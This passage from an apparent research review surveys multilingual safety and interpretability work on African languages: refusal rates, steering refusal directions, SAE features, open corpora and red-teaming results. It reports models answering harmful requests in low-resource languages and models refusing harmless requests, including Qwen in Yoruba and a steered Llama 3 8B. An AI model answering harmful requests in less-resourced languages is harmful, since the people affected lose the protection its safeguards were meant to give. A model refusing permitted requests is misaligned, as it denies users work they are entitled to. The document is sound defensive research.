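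| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% / 9% | 4% / 5% | 44% / 40% |

In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, so its 44% refusal rate does not indicate safety. Gemma's behaviour in Swahili was close to its average in high-resource languages, where it refused 94.5% of harmful requests.

Even where models failed to refuse harmful prompts, the harmfulness scores usually separated them from harmless ones. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But all scores tended to be lower in low-resource languages, so fewer harmful prompts reached the threshold for refusal. Aziz and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and strengthened the signal only on prompts above it. Across the six low-resource languages, the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and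 harmless prompts grew from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Most of Qwen's remaining failures were prompts that the method correctly flagged but the model still answered.

These results are harder to reconcile with Oppong's than the Munich results are, because both studies tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5. A negative retained signal means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones, on average, along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found the reverse along their direction, in nearly the same layer. A different sample of languages can't explain this, but the two teams used different prompts, and Aziz's direction came from ten languages instead of one. Aziz's harmful and harmless prompts also came from separate collections, so the scores may partly reflect their topic or style. Calculating both measures on the same prompts would show which of these differences matters.

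In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) tried to restore refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala using only English activations. Faruna, an independent researcher, ran the smaller models on one consumer graphics card. In Llama 3.1 70B, the method restored refusals to nearly all the harmful requests in the four languages. The smaller models often replied only that they were unsure of the language, and Llama 3 8B also refused nearly every harmless request. Using a single feature from a ready-made sparse autoencoder (SAE) disturbed Llama 3 8B less, but Faruna did not measure how many harmless requests the model refused with this approach.

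Faruna's measure of "refusal centroid drift" is less useful. It compares average activations on harmful prompts in two languages, so it also reflects every other difference between them. Igala has a lower drift than Swahili (0.55 compared with 0.95) but also a much lower refusal rate (16% compared with 46%). Faruna had earlier used the same name, in *LSR* (2026), for the loss of refusals in a closed Gemini model, based on only 14 prompts per language. The Igala figure there is also 0.55, but it measures something different.

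### What open models and corpora make possible

*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) presents MzansiLM, a language model that a University of Cape Town team trained from scratch on all eleven official written languages of South Africa. It has 125 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, and researchers could study its internals in much the same way. Its training text is public. Training took four 80 GB GPUs about 27 hours, which would cost roughly $220 to $430 at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour.

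Nine of the eleven languages are Bantu, and these offer a richer test of agreement than English or Spanish. In isiZulu, "the boy is walking" is *umfana uyahamba* and "the boys are walking" is *abafana bayahamba*, but "the old woman is walking" is *isalukazi siyahamba*. The verb's prefix depends on the noun's class, which involves more than singular and plural. A model has to produce the right prefix immediately after the noun, so activation patching would suit the task well if the tokenizer separates the prefix from the rest of the verb. None of the studies here has tried this.

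MzansiLM may be too weak for many other experiments. After training on a specific task, it turned data into isiXhosa sentences better than a 13-billion-parameter model did. Without task-specific training, it performed near chance on reasoning tests, but so did much larger models.

Larger collections of text could support better models. The African Languages Lab, founded in 2020, has assembled 19 billion tokens in 40 languages and 12,628 hours of speech. Most of the team members that Issaka and colleagues list are at American universities. *AfriNLLB* (2026) adds small open translation models for ten languages spoken in Africa, including Wolof and Lingala. Researchers could study these models directly or use them to draft test sentences.

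### What is still missing

The text is spread unevenly across languages. The Lab has 2.94 billion tokens of Amharic but only 121 million of Luganda. In MzansiText, Afrikaans and English make up 84% of the tokens, while siSwati has 1.9 million and isiNdebele about 800,000. Lombard and colleagues tried limiting Afrikaans and English to a quarter each, but the model got worse.

SAEs trained on as few as 5 million activations can reconstruct a model's activations fairly well, so the Luganda text would be enough to train a basic SAE, but the siSwati and isiNdebele text would not. None of the studies here trained an SAE on African-language text, and Faruna chose the feature for restoring refusals based on its response to English prompts.

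Tokenizers have the same imbalance. Lombard and colleagues trained a tokenizer specifically for MzansiLM, but they used the same text, so its vocabulary probably suits Afrikaans and English best. The garbled Amharic in Oppong's study shows how much poor tokenization can interfere with an experiment.

People who can check the data are also scarce. Oppong's team included native speakers of every language it studied, while one person labelled the answers in Faruna's study. Automatic tools can partly replace human checkers, but they need African-language data too. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a refusal detector on African-language examples. The detector scored over 90 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed refusals and false alarms, while an existing multilingual detector scored under 70.

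### Weak models or neglect

One explanation for the shortage of research is that models handle African languages too poorly to be worth interpreting. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) supports this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 101 never refused a harmful request in Yoruba, even though Aya 101 had Yoruba in its training data. The study attributes much of the low measured harm to answers that missed the point of the request. Aziz and colleagues did record some Yoruba refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, so the refusal rate depends on the prompts and on how researchers judge the answers.

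Models also tend to perform better in languages with more available text. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Swahili, the best-resourced of 14 African languages, consistently scores highest, and Wolof is among the weakest.

But results in the same report undermine that explanation for several languages. Gemini 2.0 classified topics in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. Gemma 2 9B, whose activations researchers can examine, also reliably distinguished harmful from harmless requests in Swahili. Models therefore show behaviour in Swahili worth explaining. Yet the main circuit comparisons, some of which used Gemma models, included no African language, and for Swahili the better explanation is lack of attention.

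Researchers can learn from a model's internals even if it fails at a task. Aziz and colleagues learned most from prompts where the models failed, because a probe can show whether information is present when the answer is wrong. But tracing a complete circuit requires a task the model can do. For Twi or Igala, researchers may have to wait for a better model, and building one depends on the same text and speakers that interpretability researchers need.
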